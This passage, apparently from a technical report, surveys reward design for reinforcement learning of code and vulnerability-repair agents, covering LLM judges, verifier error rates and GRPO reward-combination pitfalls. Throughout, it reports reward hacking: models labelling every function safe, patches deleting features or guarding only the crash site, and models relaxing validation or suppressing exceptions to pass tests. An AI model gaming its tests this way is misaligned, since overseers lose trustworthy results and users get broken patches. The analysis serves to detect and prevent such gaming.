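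The judge is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M, which is also the starting point for the policy that Wen and colleagues train. When they prompted this model to repair the 435 vulnerabilities in PrimeVul's test set, it reproduced the human fix for only 43. Recognising a correct fix is probably easier than writing one, but a judge and a policy that began as the same model are likely to misread the same code.

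After training, Vul-R2 reproduced the human fix for 108 of the 435 vulnerabilities (24.83%), compared with 59 for ordinary fine-tuning. A version trained without the judge, using only rule-based checks of correctness, reproduced 101. On a second dataset, SVEN, Vul-R2 reproduced 144 fixes with the judge and 143 without it. A difference of seven fixes could easily be chance, though Wen and colleagues call the judge's effect substantial.

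The paper argues that a judge helps because many vulnerabilities have several correct fixes. But its main metric counts an answer only if it matches the human fix token for token, so it can't show whether the model learned to write valid alternatives. The evaluation also didn't run any of the patches, so it's unknown how many wrong ones the judge rewarded.

### R4P: a verifier that compares patches

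Xu and colleagues trained a verifier, R4P, instead of prompting an existing model. Its input is an issue description and four candidate patches, without the tests, the developers' patch, the rest of the repository or a record of how an agent produced each patch. R4P generates written reasoning about the patches and then lists the ones it labels correct, which may be all of them or none.

To get training data, Xu and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write six patches for each of 2,438 issues. About 30% of the patches were correct, so they removed some of the wrong ones to balance the set. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the remaining patches with GRPO. The reward is the share of the four patches that R4P classifies correctly, or 0 if the answer is in the wrong format. For example, if only patch 1 is correct and R4P lists patches 1 and 3 as correct, the reward is 0.75.

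When a model compares patches, a mistake that is easy to overlook in one stands out next to a patch that avoids it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one patch reads `dict.value` where another uses `dict.get(value, None)`. Comparison also makes blind guesses less likely to earn full reward. Half of them do when the model judges one patch at a time, but a group of four has 16 possible answers.

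R4P was tested on 1,340 patches that four agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects. About half of the patches were correct.

| Verifier | Accuracy | F1 | All four patches right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one patch at a time | 55.9% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, groups of four | 61.9% | 44.5% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI o3, groups of four | 71.5% | 57.4% | 36.4% |
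| Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups of four | 72.7% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| R4P, groups of four | 72.2% | 63.3% | 41.8% |

Judging patches one at a time led to many false accepts, because models tend to overrate a patch that they read in isolation.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with SWE-bench Verified's tests, which contain errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. Some of R4P's verdicts may therefore have been wrongly marked as correct or incorrect.

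Xu and colleagues then used R4P as the only source of reward for Mini-SE, a simple agent based on Qwen3-32B that searches and edits code but doesn't run it. Within 300 training steps, Mini-SE solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified's issues on the first attempt, about ten percentage points more than before training. The benchmark's tests determined which issues counted as solved, so this gain doesn't depend on R4P's judgments. When Mini-SE wrote 16 patches per issue and R4P chose one, the rate rose to 32.8%. Xu and colleagues didn't compare Mini-SE with an agent trained in the same way on test results, so it is hard to say how much performance, if any, was lost by replacing the tests with R4P.

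R4P took less than a second per patch on two GPUs, while running the tests took about 50 seconds on a 64-core server. However, R4P seems poorly suited to security fixes, which can be as short as the one-line reference patch for the record parser. Its accuracy rises with the number of lines a patch changes, and Xu and colleagues advise against rewarding extremely short patches.

### Combining a reward model with tests

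A reward model can also read the whole record of an agent's work. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read up to 256,000 tokens of this record and predict YES or NO for whether the agent solved the issue. They labelled the training examples by running tests. The probability of YES relative to NO gives a score between 0 and 1, so two attempts that both fail the tests can still get different scores.

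Shum and colleagues warn that a common test for choosing reward models may not predict how well they work in training. In the test, the reward model picks the best of several attempts, and developers measure how many more issues this solves. Two early versions did almost equally well, adding 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the researchers used them as rewards, though, one led to steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

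Picking the best attempt depends only on which one gets the highest score, but RL uses the scores of all of them. Shum and colleagues therefore measure two more properties, AUC and calibration. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUCs of the two versions differed by 0.095. Calibration is how closely scores match actual success rates. If a verifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores 0.9 are correct. The version that worked was three times better calibrated. Even the final SWE-RM has an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, depending on which model made the attempts, so when it compares a correct attempt with a wrong one, it scores the wrong one higher roughly a quarter of the time.

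For training, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score to the test result:

$$r = \text{score} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attempt that passes the tests gets a reward between 1 and 2, and one that fails gets at most 1, so SWE-RM can't raise a failed attempt's reward above a passing one's. The model trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for training on tests alone. Training on SWE-RM alone led to faster progress at first but weaker results later. The table gives results on three other benchmarks.

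| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 32.5% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 31.3% |
| A poorly calibrated reward model only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 15.0% |

When every attempt in a group fails, the combination still teaches the model to prefer some wrong patches to others, a weakness it shares with similarity rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even small differences in score. If seven failed attempts score 0.10 and the eighth scores 0.14, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65. On the hardest tasks, the model would then learn entirely from SWE-RM's scores for wrong patches.

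*SWE-World* (2026) describes a reward model that reads the tests, predicts the outcome of running them on the patch, and writes a simulated test report before giving a pass or fail. The report makes the verdict easier to check, but the verdict is still a prediction. Memory errors would probably be harder to predict than the results of the ordinary unit tests the model was built for, because whether a copy overflows can depend on values computed far away in the program.

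### How often judges are wrong

Rajan checked a judge's verdicts by running the code. His system searches for wrong patches that pass a task's tests, has a language model write a new test to catch each one, and uses a judge to decide whether the new test blocks the wrong patch. A test blocks a wrong patch if it fails on that patch and passes on the reference patch. The judge returned "blocks" 92 times. Execution could settle 61 of those verdicts, and 30 of the 61 were wrong.

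In 14 of the 30 cases, the new test failed on the reference patch. For example, one test required Django's `escape()` function to decode HTML entities, but the function encodes them. In the other 16 cases, the wrong patch also passed the new test. Running every test on the reference patch first removes errors like the `escape()` one, but the judge was still wrong on 16 of 42 verdicts. In the run without this filter, the judge classified seven of eight weak test suites as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

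The judge assessed tests here rather than patches, but the skill is much the same, since the judge has to work out from the source code what a program will do on a particular input. The tasks come from only two Python projects, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct verdicts runs from 39% to 63%.

Rajan also cites a figure of 55.4% for judges that look for malicious repairs. This is the average accuracy that Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. They gave four language models patches written by repair agents, along with a static analyser's findings, and asked whether each patch contained a deliberately induced weakness. The average rose to 65.9% when the judges could also read the issue that the agent had been asked to fix. The task is difficult because the harmful code was meant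 to look like ordinary maintenance.

Repeated runs of the same judge can also disagree, which was Xiaomi's reason for not using one on PoCs. R4P is fairly stable. When Xu and colleagues sampled its answers 32 times, 88.8% of patches got the same verdict every time. R4P misjudges about 28% of patches, but its verdict varies on only about 11%. If the same patches were used for both measurements, at least 17% of patches, most of those it misjudges, get the same wrong verdict in all 32 runs, and a majority vote would not correct those verdicts.

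A verifier that compares patches can also be inconsistent because of how it groups them. R4P splits larger sets of patches into groups of four, and its accuracy depends on how similar the patches in a group are. Two identical patches could therefore end up in different groups and get different verdicts. A designer could avoid this by merging identical patches before grading.

Judges built on different models disagree too, even with execution results. In another part of his audit, Rajan had a language model write scripts that call the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and he ran them on the reference patch and the patch under review. For 169 patches that behaved differently from the reference on a case the issue describes, the same model then reviewed the issue, both patches and the results, and decided whether the difference was an error or harmless, such as a change in formatting. It could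 dismiss a difference but not add one.

A reviewer based on another model agreed with the original reviewer on 79% of the 169 patches, for a kappa of 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A fresh copy of the original reviewer agreed with it on 90% of a sample of 40, for a kappa of 0.77. No person labelled these cases, so agreement between the reviewers doesn't prove that they were right.

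### Why average accuracy is misleading

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard patching tasks and 100 are correct. A judge gives the right verdict on 90% of the correct patches and 90% of the wrong ones. It accepts 90 correct patches and 10% of the 900 wrong ones, which is another 90, so half of the patches it rewards are wrong.

In general, if a share *p* of patches is correct, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the correct patches and rejects a share *b* of the wrong ones, the share of rewarded patches that are correct is

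$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)}$$

When few attempts succeed, *b* matters much more than *a*. The next table shows how three judges would handle the 1,000 attempts. All three would score 90% on a test set with equal numbers of correct and wrong patches.

| Judge | Accepts correct patches | Rejects wrong patches | Correct patches rewarded | Wrong patches rewarded | Share of rewarded patches that are wrong |
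|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 81% | 99% | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Balanced | 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Lenient | 99% | 81% | 99 | 171 | 63% |

A benchmark that reports only average accuracy can't distinguish these judges. The balanced judge also gets worse on harder tasks. If only 2% of attempts are correct, 84% of the patches it rewards are wrong.

GRPO makes some of these errors more harmful. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of being correct, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct patch. The balanced judge accepts at least one patch in 57% of those groups, so in about a quarter of all groups, training encourages only incorrect patches.

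Noisy rewards can still be useful. The balanced judge accepts a correct patch nine times as often as a wrong one, so if its errors were random, training would on average push the model toward correct patches. Mini-SE improved when trained with R4P's rewards, which is some evidence for this. It initially solved about 16% of the benchmark's issues. If its success rate on the training issues was similar, and R4P was equally accurate on correct and wrong patches, about two thirds of the patches R4P rewarded early in training were wrong. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that the benefit of extra training data can outweigh the harm from noise.

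The larger danger is that a judge's errors follow a pattern. Suppose 90 of the 900 wrong patches put a length check next to the crash, with a clear comment explaining the bug, and the judge accepts all of these and rejects the other 810. Its accuracy on wrong patches is still 90%, but a patch in this style always gets the reward, while a correct patch gets it nine times in ten. Training can therefore move the model toward this style, and if every attempt used it, the judge would accept them all even though none were correct.

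A judge's accuracy on patches collected before training is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on patches the agent produces during training. R4P's weights stay fixed while the agent improves, which Xu and colleagues list as a limitation. They suggest periodically comparing its verdicts with test results on issues that have good tests, and retraining it where the two disagree.

### Where judges help

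A test can only catch behaviour that it exercises. PatchBench's full set of checks accepted some patches that left the root cause partly unfixed, and reviewers found them by reading the code. A language model can also read the code, and could point out that a patch protects only one of several functions that need the same protection, or that it rewrites a hundred lines to fix one condition. Trad and colleagues' judges were poor at finding planted weaknesses, but they did better than the static analysers, which averaged 39.4%. Once patches have passed the tests, judges can also compare them for readability and unnecessary changes. *MiMo-V2.6* describes using graders among passing patches.

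Research on vulnerability detection offers a stronger argument for judges. The simplest reward for this task is given for correctly labelling a function as vulnerable or safe, and a model that guesses will earn it about half the time. In a pilot study for *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on worked examples and then trained it with GRPO using this reward, but the model performed worse after the RL than before it.

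They also tried rewarding the model for naming the right type of weakness, with worse results. Identifying the type is hard, but saying that a safe function is safe is comparatively easy, so the model learned to call every function safe.

*VULPO* replaces these rewards with a judge that scores the model's reasoning. The judge uses the public description of the vulnerability, the maintainers' commit message, and a rubric that checks whether the model identified the vulnerability, found the relevant code and explained the cause. A right answer with a wrong explanation gets a lower reward than one with a correct explanation. The method also adjusts the reward for how difficult each kind of answer is, to keep the model from defaulting to "safe". The trained model was right about both the vulnerable and the patched version of a function in 22.6% of pairs, about three times the original model's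 rate.

*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026), a later study from the same group, compares several rewards and reaches the same conclusion. Rewarding the correct label led to reward hacking, while judging the root cause made training more reliable. Results also varied with the judge model. In *VULPO*, the same judging protocol provides the reward and measures the final performance, so part of the improvement may come from learning what the judge scores highly. The code-graph reward in the previous section checked reasoning without a judge, by comparing the numbers of the graph nodes that the model cited, and produced a similar benefit.

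The case for judging explanations is weaker for patches, because a patch that works is useful even if the model's explanation is wrong. The closest equivalent to a lucky guess is a guard at the crash site, which stops the PoC without fixing the underlying bug. For the mruby bug, a rubric could state that the compiler and the virtual machine must use the same rule for when to pack arguments into an array. A judge with that rubric would have a good chance of noticing that a check in one virtual machine routine doesn't meet this requirement. If the judge could only withhold reward from patches that had passed every executed check, its errors would deny reward to some correct patches but could never add a false accept.

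## Choosing the primary reward and adding auxiliary signals

Auxiliary signals can include static analysers, similarity scores, measures of patch size, and a judge that can only withhold reward from patches that have passed every executed check. How the designer combines these signals with the primary reward matters as much as which ones they choose. Under several common formulas, an auxiliary signal can determine which attempts the model learns from, sometimes even when its weight is tiny.

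### What a primary reward needs

A primary reward should be tied to the goal of patching, which is to remove the vulnerability and keep the program working. It should be hard to earn with an incorrect patch, even over thousands of attempts. It should also be deterministic, so that the same patch always gets the same reward, and light enough on compute to calculate for every rollout.

| Signal | Tied to the goal | Hard to satisfy wrongly | Deterministic | Affordable |
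|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Yes, for the inputs it covers | Yes, with a full set of checks | Mostly, without unstable tests | Often minutes per patch |
| Static analyser | Partly | No, hiding or deleting code silences it | Yes | Usually less than execution |
| Similarity to the reference patch | Weakly | No, a near-copy can leave the bug in place | Yes | Almost free |
| LLM judge | Yes, in principle | Not reliably | Often not | Under a second to minutes per patch |

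The first two properties matter most, because a fast and repeatable check that measures the wrong thing will still train the model toward the wrong behavior. Execution is the only signal in the table that does well on those first two properties. Its main weaknesses are build time and unstable tests, which engineering can reduce.

Masud and colleagues advise designers to start from the most faithful check available for a task, which for testable patches is execution. Where execution is too slow to use on every attempt, they suggest using it selectively and using other signals to help choose among candidates. Similarity and learned verifiers are substitutes for execution when the patches cannot be run.

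Their decision table puts vulnerability repair in the last group. This placement fits much of the work they surveyed, which goes up to December 2025 and often uses datasets of fix commits such as Big-Vul, but it doesn't fit the tasks in ARVO or PatchBench, which come with a working build and a PoC. For those tasks, their advice for ordinary program repair is the better guide, since it allows other signals only to refine the execution reward.

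### How a weighted sum can favour a broken patch

The simplest way to combine signals is to give each score $s_k$ a weight $w_k$ and add them up:

$$R = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

DeepSource, a company that makes code-analysis tools, uses this formula in DeepSource Gym, a prototype training environment. The task is to fix a Go library's path traversal bug, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended directory. The formula gives the largest weight to a static checker written for this vulnerability. DeepSource describes the weights as illustrative and expects users to change them.

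The table applies these weights to two hypothetical patches. One deletes the vulnerable feature, and the other fixes the bug correctly but adds one lint warning (a complaint about code quality). The example assumes that one new warning reduces the "no new issues" score to 0 and that the tests include ordinary use of the feature.

| Component | Weight | Deleted feature | True fix with a lint warning |
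|---|---|---|---|
| Checker is silent | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| No new issues | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Tests pass | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Code quality | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Small change | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.80** | **0.75** |
| **Weighted sum times test result** | | **0** | **0.75** |

The patch that deletes the feature scores higher because passing the tests is worth less than avoiding a lint warning. If the two patches were in the same GRPO group, training would favour the deletion. Multiplying the sum by the test result fixes this, because every patch that fails the tests then scores zero.

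DeepSource's own trial produced a similar score for a broken patch. Ten models made 29 attempts, all of which silenced the checker. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the tests in two of its three attempts because the path traversal still worked, yet those attempts scored about 0.80. DeepSource presents this as evidence that the design works, since the score would have been 0.997 if the tests had not counted against the patch. The lower score ranks the broken patches below a clean fix but, as the table shows, not below every correct fix. DeepSource had not yet trained a model with this reward, and it expects large training runs to reveal exploits it hasn't anticipated.

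A weighted sum guarantees that every pass outranks every failure only if the primary reward has more than half the total weight. Otherwise, a failed attempt with perfect auxiliary scores can match or beat a pass with poor ones. Masud and colleagues found fixed weighted sums common in the work they surveyed and warn against sums in which auxiliary scores can offset failed execution. They also ask researchers to report how much their results depend on the weights.

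### Why a small weight may not help

Under GRPO, giving an auxiliary signal a very small weight doesn't always limit its influence. Suppose all four rollouts in a group fail, and their auxiliary scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With a weight of *w*, the rewards are 0.2*w*, 0.4*w*, 0.6*w* and 0.8*w*. Their mean is 0.5*w* and their standard deviation is about 0.224*w*. The advantage of the best-scoring failure is therefore

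$$\frac{0.8w - 0.5w}{0.224w} \approx 1.34$$

The weight *w* cancels out, so the four advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 whether *w* is 0.5 or 0.001. Many implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when *w* is extremely small. If the auxiliary score came from a static analyser, training would most strongly reinforce the failed patch with the fewest warnings, which could be an empty patch.

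In a group with both passes and failures, a small weight keeps the auxiliary score's effect on the advantages small. If the rollout with an auxiliary score of 0.2 had passed and *w* were 0.01, its advantage would be about +1.73, and the three failures would each get between −0.57 and −0.58.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences when every attempt passes. DeepSource argues that a task every model solves can still be useful for training, because models can learn to make smaller changes. But GPT-5.4's three attempts scored within 0.001 of one another, and the division would make that difference count as much as a split between passes and failures.

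Designers can avoid this by leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does. With a weight of 0.05, the four failures would then have advantages between −0.015 and +0.015, compared with about +0.75 for a single pass in a group of four. Designers can also filter out unanimous groups, as DAPO does, but the filter has to use the primary result. If it uses the combined reward, a group of four failures with different auxiliary scores looks mixed and stays in training.

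### Multiplication, tie-breaks and penalties

Let *P* be 1 if an attempt passes the primary check and 0 if it fails, and let *Q* be an auxiliary score from 0 to 1. Multiplying them gives

$$R = P\,Q$$

Every failed attempt earns zero, so the auxiliary score can't create differences among failures. The risk is that a correct patch with $Q = 0$ gets the same reward as a failure, which could happen if an analyser doesn't recognise a valid safeguard.

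A tie-break limits how much a pass can lose:

$$R = P\,(1 - c + cQ)$$

With $c = 0.2$, every pass earns between 0.8 and 1. A penalty works in a similar way. If *B* is 1 when an auxiliary signal flags the patch and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = P\,(1 - cB)$$

The factor *P* also keeps the penalty from applying to failed attempts. If the formula were $R = P - cB$, then in a group where every attempt fails, GRPO would reward the ones without a flag, such as an empty patch.

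*SecureCodeRL*'s penalty for serious warnings on code that passes its tests raises the question of how large *c* should be. Keeping *c* below 1 makes every penalised pass outrank every failure, but GRPO can still train the model against a penalised pass. Suppose seven of eight attempts pass, an analyser flags one of the seven, and *c* is 0.3. The mean reward is 0.84 and the flagged patch earns 0.7, so its advantage is negative. In general, when *k* of *G* attempts pass and one pass has a flag, that patch keeps a positive advantage only if

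$$c < \frac{G-k}{G-1}$$

If seven of the eight patches pass, a penalty above 0.14 makes the flagged patch's advantage negative. That limit rises to 0.86 if only two pass, and if all eight pass, any penalty makes the advantage negative. A designer who expects many false warnings should therefore use a small penalty, or send flagged patches to a human reviewer without changing their reward.

*MiMo-V2.6* uses a penalty to discourage needlessly long attempts. In its simplest form, the penalised reward of a passing rollout is

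$$\tilde R_i = R_i - X \cdot \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\ell_i/\ell^\star - 1 - \delta}{s - \delta},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens the model generated, $\ell^\star$ is a reference length taken from the group's successful attempts, and $\delta$ is the excess the designer tolerates. The deduction grows with the excess up to a maximum of *X*, reached at an excess of *s*. For example, if *X* is 0.2, $\delta$ is 0.1 and *s* is 1.1, an attempt 60% longer than the reference loses 0.1. The penalty applies only to successful attempts in groups with a high enough pass rate, so the model can still try long solutions to difficult tasks.

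### Xiaomi's methods for ranking passing solutions

*MiMo-V2.6* describes two ways of using a language model to distinguish better passing solutions from worse ones in general coding tasks. Xiaomi doesn't use them for its PoC tasks, where it wants a reward without a judge.

Groupwise reward synthesis is for some of the tasks the model usually solves. Before training, an agent compares several attempts at each task and writes two rubrics for it. The solution rubric covers things like edge cases and consistency with the surrounding code. The behaviour rubric covers how the model worked, such as whether it checked the effects of its changes. During training, a grader enters each rollout's environment and scores it against both. The reward is

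$$R = P\,Q_{\text{solution}}\,Q_{\text{behaviour}}$$

where *P* is the test result and each *Q* is a rubric score. A passing patch with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would get 0.72, one with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 would get 0.45, and a failed patch gets 0. Even a group in which every attempt passes can therefore provide a training signal. Xiaomi's training system otherwise discards such groups, so these tasks are presumably exempt. The behaviour score could be a problem for security work, because it lowers the reward for a correct patch if the model reached it in a way the rubric didn't anticipate. The published comparison runs don't test this method.

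Xiaomi uses groupwise advantage redistribution for the remaining coding tasks. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail under the name GAGAR. It applies to groups with at least one pass and one failure. A language-model agent acts as the grader. It gets all the attempts with their patches and test results, and can read the repository and run further checks. If it confirms that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside solution, that attempt's reward becomes 0.

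The grader scores every remaining passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria: the approach (30% of the total), precision (25%), minimality (20%), side effects (15%) and consistency with the codebase (10%). It must cite evidence for negative assessments. The scores and any serious problems determine a factor *f* for each patch. The best patch in the top tier gets 1 and the others get 0.9. Middle-tier patches get between 0.4 and 0.85, and bottom-tier patches, which include workarounds written for specific tests, get 0.2.

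The advantages start as $A_i = R_i - \bar R$, without division by the standard deviation. GAGAR multiplies the advantage of each pass by its factor and then scales all the passes up by the same amount, $\lambda$, to restore their original total:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{passes}} A_j}{\sum_{j \in \text{passes}} f_j A_j}, \qquad A_i' = \begin{cases} \lambda f_i A_i & \text{if attempt } i \text{ passes} \\ A_i & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

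Suppose four of eight attempts pass, with factors of 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2. The table compares the advantages under GAGAR with those under two simpler ways of using the same factors.

| Attempt | Tests only | Factor applied to reward | Factor applied to advantage | GAGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, *f* = 1 | +0.50 | +0.63 | +0.50 | +0.68 |
| Pass, *f* = 0.9 | +0.50 | +0.53 | +0.45 | +0.61 |
| Pass, *f* = 0.85 | +0.50 | +0.48 | +0.43 | +0.58 |
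| Pass, *f* = 0.2 | +0.50 | −0.17 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Each of four failures | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | −0.53 | 0 |

GAGAR avoids the problems caused by discounting either the reward or the advantage. Discounting the reward gives the worst passing patch a negative advantage, so the model learns to avoid it even though it passed. If the advantage is discounted instead, it stays positive, but the group's negative advantages outweigh its positive ones.

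Under the exact formula, quality has no effect when only one attempt passes, because $\lambda$ cancels the quality factor. In practice, Dong and colleagues cap $\lambda$ at 1.5 and subtract the group's mean afterwards. If one of sixteen attempts passes with a quality factor of 0.2, the cap reduces its advantage from 0.94 to about 0.32.

Under GAGAR, a passing patch keeps a positive advantage unless the grader confirms that it used an outside solution. This protects correct patches from grader errors, but it also means that redistribution can't make up for a weak primary reward. A patch that only adds a guard at the crash site would still get a positive advantage if it passed the tests.

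### What the comparison runs found

Dong and colleagues trained MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 310-billion-parameter model, on coding tasks with and without GAGAR. In a third run, they applied the factors without restoring the total. The table shows results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-development tasks, after 28 training steps.

| Training | Tasks solved | Average turns | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
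| Tests only | 50.2% | 132.3 | 191,900 |
| Factors without redistribution | 56.2% | 143.5 | 236,000 |
| GAGAR | 62.2% | 111.6 | 172,900 |

The gap of 12 points overstates the benefit. The tests-only run reached 58.5% at step 20, but then its attempts grew much longer and its performance fell, so Dong and colleagues stopped it at step 28. GAGAR's best result was 63.4% at step 44, about five points above the tests-only run's score at step 20. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of repository repairs, the tests-only run levelled off at about 59% and GAGAR reached 62.5% at step 52.

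The run without redistribution supports the argument for restoring the total. Its policy became much more random, and its average training rollout grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens in 30 steps, compared with an increase from 46,500 to 69,900 under GAGAR.

The tests-only run failed largely because its attempts kept getting longer, and a length penalty might have prevented some of that. The comparison has no run with only tests and a length penalty, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from judging quality. Dong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 compare patches for 30 tasks. It gave GAGAR's patches an average score of 4.03 out of 5 and the tests-only patches 3.70, but it used the same five criteria as the grader in training. The separate large-scale runs combined coding with other tasks and had no control run without GAGAR.

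None of these benchmarks measures vulnerability repair. The most relevant evidence for security comes from separate audits that *MiMo-V2.6* describes without giving counts. In those audits, models trained without the grader increasingly relaxed input validation and suppressed exceptions to pass tests.

Grading takes substantial compute. Claude Opus 5 needed about 2,000 seconds per group, and Xiaomi's fine-tuned grader needs about 600. The training system grades finished groups while other rollouts continue, but grading still accounted for 12.7% of the largest model's $2.6 million RL cost, or about $330,000.

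### Filtering the training data

Designers can also use a signal to select training data without changing any reward. According to Masud and colleagues, AceCoder uses test results to choose the pairs of programs that teach a preference model which code is better. Dong and colleagues leave out attempts that infrastructure failures cut short and drop whole groups of attempts when the grader confirms that the task's evaluation is broken.

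Filtering works well for removing data that doesn't reflect the model's behavior, such as a rollout whose server crashed. Using it to control patch quality is riskier. In the shop example from the section on static analysis, both rules still warned about the correct fix. A filter that dropped every passing patch with a warning would remove that fix from training, so the model would never be rewarded for it. With a small penalty instead, the correct fix would still outrank failed attempts.

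Discarding groups where every attempt fails also wastes compute on hard tasks. If a model solves a task 1% of the time and makes sixteen attempts per group, about 85% of the groups will contain no success, so the system has to run roughly seven groups, or more than 100 rollouts, to keep one.

### When every attempt fails

The main objection to making every auxiliary signal depend on the primary result is that the model gets no signal on the tasks it most needs to learn. A weighted sum or a similarity score would at least distinguish between failed attempts.

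An all-fail group wastes compute, but a misleading signal trains the model toward wrong patches. Designers can also reduce the number of all-fail groups without weakening the primary reward. Using larger groups helps somewhat. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, every attempt fails in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64.

Easier tasks usually help more. The designer can begin with vulnerabilities the model sometimes fixes, or provide the location of the faulty function and remove that hint once the model improves. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 20%, the share of eight-attempt groups in which every attempt fails drops from 92% to 17%. The verifier is unchanged, so a patch that passes is still a real success. But the model might not learn to find the faulty function by itself, so training should eventually include tasks without the hint. DeepSource says the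 right mix of difficulties is still an open question. Its own task is easy for the strongest models but could be useful for training smaller ones.

### Milestones under weak feedback

Partial credit for milestones can also create differences between failed attempts. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, tested this on C and C++ builds from an internal build system, where the model has to repair an error that stops the code from compiling. Compilation is weak feedback here because, although a patch that doesn't compile is certainly wrong, a patch can make the code compile by deleting something the program needs.

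One study sets the reward to 0 if the code doesn't compile, 0.5 if it compiles but the repair is wrong, and 1 if the repair is correct. There are no tests, so a judge model, Kimi-K2.5, decides whether the repair does the same thing as a trimmed version of the developers' fix. The study trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder with GRPO, using eight attempts per task, and evaluated it on 400 other tasks.

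The first experiment rewarded compilation alone. The share of patches that compiled rose quickly and then fell back, while the share of correct repairs stagnated or declined slightly. The next experiment compared rewards, starting from a model that had already trained for a while on the three-level reward.

| Reward after the shared starting point | Correct repairs | Patches that compile |
|---|---|---|
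| 1 only for a correct repair | 47.5% | 84.3% |
| Three levels | 48.0% | 86.3% |
| Three levels, with scores for each step | 53.0% | 89.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that stable training requires the middle level. However, the first two rows differ by only two correct repairs out of 400 tasks. The strict reward did almost as well, probably because the model already solved nearly half the tasks and few groups would have been all failures. The experiment provides little evidence about tasks the model almost never solves, where the objection to strict gating is strongest.

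The step scores had a larger effect. For rollouts that compile, the judge scores each step from 0 to 1 for whether it moves in the right direction and provides new information. These scores don't change the reward. In a rollout with a positive advantage, the update for step *i* is multiplied by

$$\alpha_i = \frac{s_i}{\bar s}$$

where $s_i$ is the step's score and $\bar s$ is the average over the rollout, weighted by the number of tokens in each step. A step that scores twice the average therefore counts twice as much. In a rollout with a negative advantage, low-scoring steps get the stronger push. Because the scores stay outside GRPO's normalisation, they can't change which rollout ranks higher, and they have no effect in an all-fail group where every advantage is zero.

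The model with step scores solved 36 tasks that the model without them failed, and failed 16 that the other solved. It also took fewer steps, averaging 17.0 rather than 23.5. The same judge provided the reward and measured the results, but Li and colleagues had people check 400 of its verdicts, and these reviewers agreed with 90%. Of the 200 repairs the judge accepted, the reviewers rejected 24, including 11 that only suppressed the error message. After correcting for the judge's errors, Li and colleagues estimate the gain at 6.2 points.

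Their middle level wouldn't transfer directly to security patching. A broken build has to change before it compiles, so compiling shows some progress. A vulnerable program already compiles and passes its regression tests, so rewarding either would give a model credit for changing nothing. A more useful milestone would require a patch to stop the PoC and also pass the regression tests. But guards at the crash site often meet that standard, and they would get the highest advantages in a group without a complete fix. So for patching, hints are probably a safer first choice than partial credit. PoC tasks have better milestones, such as reaching the vulnerable function.

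### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping gives a model extra reward for progress during an attempt. If designed carelessly, it can change which behavior earns the most reward. For example, a model that got a small reward every time it opened the file containing the bug could earn more by repeatedly reopening the file than by fixing the bug.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state *s* of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, that says how promising it is. Moving from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an extra reward of

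$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), opening the right file might earn 0.3, but closing it again would cost 0.3. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it. They also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any other extra reward based on moves between states could make a worse policy optimal.

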